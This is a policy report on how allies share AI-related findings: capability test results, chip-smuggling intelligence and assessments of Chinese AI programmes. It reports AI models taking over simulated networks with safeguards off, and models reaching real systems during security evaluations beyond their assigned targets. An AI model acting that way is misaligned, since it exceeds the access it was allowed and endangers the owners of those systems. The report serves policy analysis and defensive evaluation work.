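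Allies should worry as much about how the decision was made as about what it decided. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress in July that an "is informed" letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) also quoted his warning that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary framework. The Commerce Department can therefore cut off an ally's access without the agreement of the departments responsible for diplomatic and military relations with that ally. An agreement between Britain and the United States on sharing AI findings would need to bind this bureau too. Otherwise, a letter to a company could stop British testers from checking what American officials told them.

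### How long an AI secret lasts

A secret loses its value when an adversary steals it, when someone else makes the same discovery, or when events make it irrelevant. AI findings can lose their value in all three ways. The first secret to be lost is usually that something is possible. Once a developer releases a model, or even announces a result, its competitors know that the goal is achievable and worth funding. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and concealed its training method and full chain of reasoning. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which performed about as well on many mathematics and coding tests, together with its weights and a paper explaining how it had trained them.

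Other estimates of the gap are similar, including the four to seven months that AISI measured on cyber tasks. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that China was about six months behind at the frontier, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). RUSI considers the evidence for such figures contestable, and points out that closed models still had an advantage in the hardest kinds of exploitation. Even if the average gap is six months, it could therefore be longer for the most dangerous abilities. It could also be shorter in practice, because a skilled operator with good tools can get far more out of a weaker model. In either case, no government can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, a point Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) makes about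 published weights in general.

People also carry secrets between companies. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade secret law forbids engineers to take files or confidential methods, but it is hard to prove that a new employer's idea came from the old one. Nationality rules are a crude solution because they would exclude thousands of foreign researchers who have no intention of leaking anything, yet would not stop an American citizen from moving to a rival. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, thought the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China, taking their knowledge with them. The order probably ended too soon to test his prediction.

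Weights can stay secret for longer. They are a large file that a developer can lock away and monitor, and no rival will arrive at the same numbers by chance. Sharing them widely risks a leak. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began giving them to approved researchers. Even weights that never leak lose their value as other models catch up, and rivals can use distillation to copy some of what a model does without access to its weights.

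Exact methods fall in between. A published paper may give the general idea of a training technique but leave out the data, settings and failed attempts that made it work, much as Zippe's report left out later improvements to the centrifuge. These details can be worth stealing. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and the software that ran its data centres, to benefit China. Even if a developer keeps its details secret, it may lose its lead because another laboratory may find a different method that works as well.

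For allies, these different lifetimes matter more than the average lifetime, because the warnings their network defenders need go out of date first. Model weights and training details are worth withholding for much longer, and an ally can usually defend itself without them.

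## Sharing findings about dangerous model capabilities

When testers find that a model can break into networks, an allied government may ask them for the conclusion, the evidence behind it, the test method, or use of the model itself. Each lets the ally do different things and exposes the supplier to different risks, though people often call all of them "access".

### What an ally can ask for

A conclusion may be a single sentence, for instance that a certain model, with its safeguards off, can take over a company network without human help. A minister can act on that by warning hospitals, shortening the deadline for installing security updates or paying for more defenders. The sentence contains no instructions for an attacker, but rival developers would learn from it what is now possible, and it might embarrass the model's developer just before a launch.

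The evidence consists of transcripts, logs of the model's commands, and counts of successes and failures. An ally's experts can use it to check whether the model did what the testers reported, to see which defences slowed it, and to look for faults in the test. But an attacker could follow the log of a successful attack, and a rival developer could train its own model on the transcripts.

The method is the test itself, which consists of the simulated network, the task, the software that lets the model use tools, and the scoring rules. An ally that has the test can run it on any model it can get, including downloadable Chinese models, and compare the scores. The supplier's main worry is that the test will leak into training data. A model trained on the test can score well without being any more dangerous, so the test would no longer reliably measure how dangerous models are. If a government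 modelled the test on its own networks, a leak would also show an enemy how it defends them.

An ally with access to the model can search its own systems for flaws. The AI Security Institute tried this on a copy of its research platform. It reported that in two weeks its staff and a range of frontier models found several real problems, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. Staff then fixed these problems, which a foreign government's report would not have revealed.

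Lending a model is also the riskiest of the four. An official could use it to attack someone else's network, and the model may go beyond its assigned targets without being told to. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed credentials. The borrowing state also takes a risk if the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer may be able to see which systems the state is worried about and what the model finds there.

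### Britain's April test and the rest of Europe

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to about 40 other organisations. AISI tested the model and published its assessment within days. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI said it could not be certain that the model could attack well-defended systems.

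This was a useful warning with a sensible caveat, but a government without the model would have struggled to check it. With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent, by the usual statistical reckoning, with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. The figure also applied to only one version of the model. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Chance could explain that rise, but it is a less convincing explanation for the newer version's three successes in ten on a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before.

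The software around a model can matter as much as the model version. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, scored models on how well they attacked a test network. Claude Mythos scored 80 and the next best model 49, but cheap software erased the ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. An ally that hears only which model ranked first may therefore prepare for the wrong one. It also has to consider whether the developer is exaggerating to impress customers. Testers with access to the model could settle much of this in a few days.

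Most of Europe had no such testers to send. Of the eight national cyber security agencies whose officials spoke to Politico that April, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic about Mythos. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* quotes the BSI's head, Claudia Plattner, as saying that the talks had given the agency insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it. ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, would not say whether it was in contact with Anthropic. Even within the US government, not every agency had access. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that the NSA and CAISI had the model, but CISA, which protects American civilian networks, did not.

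The Decoder attributes Europe's exclusion mainly to a lack of testers who could work at Anthropic's level. AISI had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and had tested at least 16 models. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff but was struggling to recruit specialists on its pay scales. Laura Caroli, who worked on the EU's AI Act, explained the exclusion by saying that Anthropic did not yet face the Act's binding obligations because it had not put the model on the European market. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true.

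The delay mattered because there was little time to prepare. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 showed that by July, a model anyone could download could sometimes complete an attack of the same kind. A European agency that had begun testing in April would have had about three months to prepare.

### The model Britain did not get

Events in September made it harder to believe that other allies could gain access through skill at testing, as Britain may have done in April. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved Glasswing partners on 1 September, and the Financial Times then reported that the company had not let AISI test it beforehand. According to the newspaper, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and comparable American organisations had received it.

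Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision or respond to questions from the technology site ITPro. The British government did not dispute the report. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The report is therefore credible, but Anthropic's reason is unconfirmed.

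British officials reportedly feared a protectionist turn among American developers, in line with the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expected this to continue, arguing that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggested that Washington could see a British-led network of testing institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech but offered no evidence that it had influenced Anthropic.

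Anthropic may have thought AISI didn't need to examine Mythos 5.1 because it was an update to a model AISI had already examined, but that would not explain why American testers got it. Other events that month count against a general policy of excluding foreign testers. OpenAI was still giving AISI access to its newest model. ENISA began testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks, though Bloomberg reported that it still had no access to 5.1. These events fit a delay for foreign testers at one company somewhat better than a refusal to work with them, but one withheld model is weak evidence for either.

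Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. If he is right, leaving Britain out also hurts the United States, because AISI may catch something that American testers miss. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and artists' rights, concluded that an institute relying on voluntary testing "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory.

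### What AISI found in November

On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, in every completed run and without human help. This was its next major result, and it concerned the question the April test had left open. AISI staff had spent five months designing, building and securing the network with SpecterOps, a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design. Unlike earlier AISI networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find, and it followed much of the standard advice on defence.

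| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are much stronger evidence than three in ten, since a model with a true success rate below about 74 per cent would be unlikely to succeed every time. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier networks.

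AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup mistake gave the model a head start. An ally that heard only "12 out of 12" would not know about these limits. With the logs, its experts could estimate how much the mistake had helped.

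Irregular, a private company that tested GPT-6 Astra, reached a more cautious conclusion. It also judged that attackers could use the model to do real damage, but found that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 52 per cent on evasion, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion is presumably the skill it would most need against an alert security team, which Zero Energy did not have. Both sets of testers may well be right, because they could mean different things by a hardened network. A government that received only their conclusions would struggle to reconcile them.

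AISI said its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI has two tests for that rating. A model meets the first if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It meets the second if it can devise and carry out a new strategy against hardened targets, given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is better evidence for the second test, because it is a single simulated network and the first test concerns many real systems.

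Even so, people outside the test could use the conclusion immediately. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, released the day AISI published, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their cyber risk. It advised them to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. A hospital in Canada or Estonia could follow that advice without a clearance or a copy of the model, but the advice is too general to show which of the hospital's machines an attacker would reach first.

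Britain also had the findings before the public did. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release, and published the results on 1 December, 18 days after testing ended. OpenAI launched the model in between. If Britain wanted to warn Australia before the launch, it would have had to do so privately, on whatever terms OpenAI had set.

The test network itself may now be the easiest thing for AISI to share. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." If the best models always beat the test, it can no longer rank them, so AISI would lose less if details leaked. Allies could still use it to check when downloadable models reach the same level. The NCSC and SpecterOps might object, because the design reflects how they think companies should defend themselves.

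### OpenAI's models for NATO

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it was supplying cyber security models directly to NATO's core institutions through the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a month, counting both input and output. The figure shows heavy use but does not measure how many flaws NATO found or fixed.

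The access comes through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders it has vetted. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes two levels of access. One offers OpenAI's mainstream models for common defensive tasks, and the other gives approved organisations specialised cyber models for more sensitive work. France's cyber security agency, national agencies in Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry also have access. Tucker's (2026) *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* reports that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in a November exercise with OpenAI's help.

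European agencies have published better evidence of what such access can do. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and fixes are available for all four. ENISA and the EU institutions' emergency response team also used models from several companies to review 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them. Polish researchers used the models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik network equipment, checked the findings on real systems, and confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped the attacks they had seen. These results are all from Zorz (2026), *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*.

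This access is more practical for defenders than a briefing about what a model did to somebody else's network, and it spares governments a long argument about disclosure. It does not replace the other three kinds of sharing. Defenders using Daybreak for authorised work learn what the model can find in their own software, but not what an attacker could do with the safeguards off or what OpenAI's next model can do. NATO still depends on testers such as AISI for that information.

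Allies can also lose the service, as foreign users of Anthropic's models did under the June directive. More than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the directive, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The same analysis predicts that European governments will gradually move national security data to their own systems. NATO has not committed permanently to OpenAI either. Dylan Browne, who runs the agency responsible for NATO's networks, said the experience would help it evaluate competing products.

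### Senator Warner's account

In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA had told him that Mythos broke into most American classified systems within hours.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this claim. Warner was passing on what he had heard, and *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a milder version, in which Mythos "surfaced vulnerabilities" in classified systems within hours during a government test. This version is milder because finding a flaw is easier than using it to take control. The claim about "most" systems is also hard to take literally, because the government runs a great many classified networks and keeps them apart from the internet, so someone would have had to bring the model to each one or test it on copies. It is easier to believe that the test covered a sample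 of systems and attacked them from the inside. That would still be alarming, but the test would have bypassed the isolation that normally keeps attackers out.

To judge the account, an ally would need to know which version of Mythos the NSA used, how many systems the model attacked, what access it started with, and whether those systems were live networks or copies. AISI's April caveat about well-defended systems does not contradict Warner, because the NSA may have run a harder test.

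If Warner was right, the finding concerned both a commercial product and weaknesses in US government systems, so no single owner could release all of it. Anthropic could tell Britain how capable its model was, but the US government can classify the vulnerabilities in its own systems. The NSA could describe those vulnerabilities, but might need Anthropic's consent to pass on unpublished details of the model. If only Anthropic agreed to share, British officials would learn that Mythos was very good at breaking into systems, but not whether their own resembled the ones it had entered. From the NSA alone, they might receive a list of repairs but have little idea how soon the next model would make it obsolete.

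Allies have an unusually strong claim to know about this finding because American classified systems also hold allied secrets. Security agreements commonly require a government to report the loss of a partner's information, but a successful test is not a loss, so the NSA could say nothing without breaching these agreements. It would also have a defensible reason to stay silent, since even the conclusion alone would encourage an adversary that already had a foothold in one of these networks.

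Warner's account made the conclusion public anyway, without the evidence an ally would need to assess it. The ally's best alternative was to run Mythos against its own classified systems. Stanciuc reported that only a few countries, including Britain, had initially received permission to evaluate the model. That permission would not necessarily have allowed them to use it on a classified network.

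## Sharing intelligence on the movement of AI chips

Allies can learn a good deal about the movement of AI chips on their own from unclassified records. They can also inspect shipments themselves. A Malaysian customs officer can open a crate of servers without Washington's permission, whereas AISI needs a company's consent to test a closed American model. Problems arise when one government has secret information about a shipment that only another government can stop.

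### What can be known about compute

Smugglers often buy through a shell company that exists mainly to hide the real customer. The shell company orders servers from a distributor, declares that they will stay in a country such as Malaysia, and sends them on after delivery. A company register may show that the buyer is three months old and shares a director with a firm in Shenzhen, and its bank has a record of who paid.

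Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), an account of a CBS News investigation, describes Chinese-owned companies in the United States that leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. A rented chip can stay at the location listed in its paperwork, so customs records would look normal. The cloud company's billing and login records are better evidence, though a customer can hide its identity by renting through a subsidiary.

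| Source | What it reveals | What it misses | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs and shipping records | Declared goods, sender, recipient and route | Goods under a false description, and journeys after delivery | Low |
| Company registers and bank records | Who owns and pays for a shell buyer | Owners who use stand-ins | Low for registers, confidential for banks |
| Sellers' and cloud companies' data | Serial numbers, first buyers, and who rents the chips | Resale, and customers who lie | Commercially confidential |
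| Satellite images and electricity data | Construction, cooling equipment and power use | Which chips are inside and who uses them | Low for commercial images, high for the best military ones |
| Intercepts | The real customer and the next shipment | Anything the parties do not discuss | Very high |
| Informants | Plans, false paperwork and hidden stock | Whatever the informant cannot see | Very high, since exposure endangers a person |

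Satellite images are best for finding large sites. A data centre with 100,000 recent chips needs well over 100 megawatts of power. It also needs a substation and rows of cooling equipment, which are hard to hide. Smuggled consignments are usually too small to notice in such images. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). At about 14 kilowatts each, all 130 servers would draw less than 2 megawatts, an amount that many factories use.

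Investigators can learn more by combining sources. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported far more Nvidia hardware than its usage data could account for, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. The missing servers could have gone to China or been sitting in a warehouse. To find out, someone would have to visit or already have a source inside.

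### Acting on a tip

Suppose an intercepted message reveals that a broker will move forty servers through Singapore next Thursday. The customs officer who could stop the shipment probably has no security clearance, and neither does the seller who could refuse the next order. If the case goes to court, a judge and defence lawyers will want to know what started the investigation. Each step towards enforcement exposes the intelligence to more people, eventually including the defendant. This is the disclosure dilemma in practice, because a broker who learns about the intercept will change phones.

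Officials can reduce the risk of exposing a source by sharing less intelligence. A foreign customs service needs only a container number and a date to stage an inspection that looks random. Wartime commanders similarly sent out reconnaissance before attacks to hide that they had deciphered enemy messages. But the customs service has to act without knowing why. If the tip is wrong, an honest trader's shipment is delayed by a week, and the service will be slower to help next time.

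A tip about a shipment, such as a container number, is not enough evidence for a prosecution. Investigators can use the tip to decide where to look, then build the case from invoices, seized emails and witnesses. Critics of this practice, known as parallel construction, object that it can hide from defendants how the case against them began. If American prosecutors cannot avoid using secret evidence, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets them ask a judge to accept an unclassified summary. The act does not bind courts in South Korea or the Netherlands, so an American agency whose intelligence was used in a case there would have to trust that country's rules on what the defence may see.

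Most of the countries that could act on a tip are outside the Five Eyes, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. Their powers also differ. Malaysia has required permits for exporting or transshipping American AI chips since July 2025, while Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

American prosecutors can rely less on foreign governments when a smuggling scheme begins in the United States. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that in Operation Gatekeeper, authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, and a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty. Prosecutors needed relatively little from foreign governments because the company, its owner and its records were all within their reach.

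### From an anonymous tip to charges in Singapore

Singapore's server fraud case began with an anonymous tip-off. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said in March 2025 that no foreign government had requested the investigation, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). Classified intelligence could also have started the case, since police do not have to prove a lead in court.

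Police and customs officers raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized documents and electronic records. On 27 February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud. The Tom's Hardware headline *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek* linked the servers to the Chinese AI developer, but Shanmugam had not named any Chinese buyer.

The charge suited a country that does not enforce American export rules. Prosecutors allege that the buyers made false representations when purchasing the servers, an offence that carries up to 20 years in prison. They have to prove what the buyers said and that it was untrue. A seized order form is good evidence of what the buyers said, but an intercept could not help prove either point if the government that supplied it would not let anyone mention it in court.

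The second point was harder to establish, because the servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia and might have gone further. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang*, explained that police could not rely on the companies' declarations and needed records from the United States and the destination countries. Police might have learned from secret intelligence which port to ask about, but prosecutors would still have needed a shipping record or a witness for the trial. By July 2026 Singapore had charged four people and four companies, and The Straits Times reported that the cases against the four men were pending.

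Megaspeed was part of the same police investigation, but it has not been charged. The US Commerce Department had been examining the company since 2024, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to Department of Justice (2026). In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected its premises. Singapore says it learned of Washington's interest through this inspection, on 24 June. The two governments had therefore been investigating the same company separately for about four months.

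That July, Singaporean officials asked for American help getting information from Super Micro, the American company that supplied the servers. They repeated the request several times from September and say they received little. In February 2026 police decided they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed an offence over the declarations. They warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore.

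In November, news organisations reported that American officials suspected Huang of spying for China. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) carried a Reuters report in which two sources called her a probable intelligence asset, someone who passed on information rather than a trained spy. Reuters could not verify the espionage allegations in other news reports, and Beijing rejects them. Nobody has said publicly whether American intelligence services warned their Singaporean counterparts before she left.

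The records that Singapore says it lacked belonged to a company, and nothing suggests that anyone had classified them, so secrecy is probably not to blame. American prosecutors may have held back because prosecutors rarely share evidence before an arrest, and they were probably preparing their own case over Super Micro servers, a case they announced in March 2026. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, reported that the two governments discussed the matter in Washington in mid-November and agreed to keep talking.

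### The propeller machines and the *BBC China*

Allies had similar trouble in the 1980s with COCOM, the Paris committee through which Japan and most NATO members agreed on what not to sell to the Soviet bloc. It had no treaty and no inspectors, so each member enforced the list under its own law. In 1982 and 1983 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, delivered large milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard, which could use them to shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms company, supplied the computers that controlled them. The export applications described much simpler equipment.

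Kazuo Kumagai, an employee of a trading company involved in the sale, provided the first useful lead when he wrote to COCOM in December 1985. Japan's trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. Japanese police acted only in spring 1987, after the United States presented more evidence and pressed Tokyo to act. By then the time limit for prosecuting the original sale had expired, so two managers received suspended sentences for later, smaller exports. Congress punished Toshiba with a three-year ban on sales to the US government.

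American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines quieter, but sceptics pointed out that the submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived. The best evidence would have been secret recordings of submarine noise. Secret evidence mattered for judging the damage, but ordinary contracts and export applications were enough to show that the companies had lied.

The interception of the *BBC China* in October 2003 was much faster. American and British intelligence services had penetrated the network through which Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist, sold centrifuge technology. They learned that the German-owned ship was carrying Malaysian-made parts from Dubai to Libya. At the German government's request, the shipping company sent the ship to Taranto, Italy, where officials removed the containers. Germany and Italy needed to know which ship and containers to look for,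 but not the name of an informant. Libya, which was already in secret talks with Washington and London, announced in December that it would give up its weapons programmes. The extent of the seizure's influence on that decision is disputed.

The network's suppliers were harder to prosecute. A German trial of one alleged supplier collapsed in 2006 over documents the prosecution had not produced. The Swiss government ordered the destruction of files on the Tinners, a family of engineers who had supplied Khan and then worked with the CIA. The men later received light sentences.

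Governments could stop an exceptional chip consignment as they stopped the *BBC China*, without exposing a source, provided they were willing to give up a prosecution. Most chip smuggling looks more like the Toshiba sale. A server going to a Malaysian data centre usually has a plausible innocent purpose, unlike centrifuge parts bound for Libya, and losing 130 servers would not end a Chinese AI programme. Officials need a steady supply of evidence that they can show to a sceptical ministry, which occasional intercepts will not provide.

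### The rules in December 2026

The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers likely places for diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The rule also formally abolishes President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that officials never enforced.

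The rule covers cloud rental for the first time. A company needs a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the site will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly 95 servers. Data centres already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The licence applies to the chips, which may help the department avoid the old objection that using software remotely is not an export.

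Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must now check who owns their customers, so they will collect much of the information that an intelligence service would otherwise have to find itself. The bureau also threatened to impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. It filed the rule three days after the Singaporean minister's visit to Washington ended, which was awkward because the bureau needs the help of Singapore's police.

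Congress may add location checks for exported chips through the Chip Security Act, which is not yet law. The Act would require the chips to have some means of showing whether anyone had diverted them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and signals from the chips among the options. Negotiators are considering the Act for the annual defence bill, and on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

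### Company records and location checks as a substitute for secrets

The case for these tools is that their results can be shared more freely than classified intelligence. Nvidia could tell Malaysian customs which serial numbers it had sold to a data centre in Johor, and a court could hear the evidence without anyone needing a security clearance. Officials would also need fewer informants in warehouses if chips could confirm their own location.

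In a typical signal-based design for verifying a chip's location, a trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a built-in secret key and sends back. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. A chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server there.

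The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him that they could do the tracking, though they put nothing in writing. If Foster's account is right, the technical objection is weak.

Even a reliable signal proves only where a chip is, not who is using it, so it would miss most cloud rental. A smuggler can also keep the chips offline, and officials then know only that the signal has stopped. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, when only surprise visits would stop a company from moving equipment before the inspectors arrive. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors alleged that the smugglers had set out replica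 servers to fool inspectors. The version of the bill that Rehman examined would also give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

Officials need some way to check sellers' records, because the people who keep them may be dishonest and a seller earns money on diverted servers as well as lawful ones. The Taiwanese prosecutors called Nvidia's manager the "central figure" in that scheme. A contractor linked to Super Micro pleaded guilty in October to conspiring to divert servers to China, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro's co-founder denies charges in the same $2.5 billion case, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). American officials have also reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers (Dent, *NVIDIA's smuggling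 problem is getting worse*, 2026). House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia influenced the Megaspeed inquiry, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

An American company that can locate every chip in a Dutch or Japanese data centre holds sensitive information about that country, which may worry allied governments. They would probably want their own access to the location data and a say in who else sees it.

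These objections justify continuing to use secret sources, but not relying on them for routine enforcement. If an intercept pointed to a suspicious buyer, American officials could ask the seller for the chips' serial numbers and a location check, and send Malaysia only that information. Malaysian customs would then have evidence they could use in court, and the broker would have less reason to suspect an intercept. This method fails when the seller is part of the scheme, in which case an informant may be the only way to uncover it.

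## Sharing assessments of adversary AI programmes

If allies could locate every AI chip in China, they would know how much computation Chinese engineers could use, but not what they had built with it. To assess a foreign AI programme, analysts must also estimate how good its researchers are, which training methods they know, what models they have not released, and how the country's armed forces plan to use the models. Chinese developers publish much of this information themselves, so intelligence services can concentrate on the rest.

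### What outsiders can already see

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can test the model and count its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the developer also reports how many tokens of text it used, an analyst can estimate the training computation at roughly six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The company's reported cost of $5.6 million covers only the final training run. To estimate how many chips DeepSeek has, an outsider would also need to know about its earlier experiments, including the failures.

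Published papers show who works where and the general idea behind many training methods. Unreleased models are much harder to assess. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that the Chinese might well "have things privately that are really, really good", but he offered no evidence. Sometimes the developer discloses what such a model can do. In August 2026 Z.ai, a Beijing company, announced that it would hold back the weights of its new GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A spy inside Z.ai could have warned allied defenders earlier, but perhaps only by a few weeks.

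There is less public evidence of military plans. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, judged that China's army and defence industry had "very likely" used generative AI models, some of them foreign, to develop intelligence tools, and that the army had "likely" bought such AI for intelligence work. An unnamed American official alleged that DeepSeek was helping the Chinese military, but China's defence ministry called the allegation a slander (Jiang, 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*).

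Tests of models may also miss what Beijing most wants from AI. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were aiming for wide use of AI in factories, hospitals and government rather than for artificial general intelligence. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, argued in The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and connects them to better data and command systems. If he is right, an informant in a Chinese command post could be more useful than more test scores.

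### Measuring the gap

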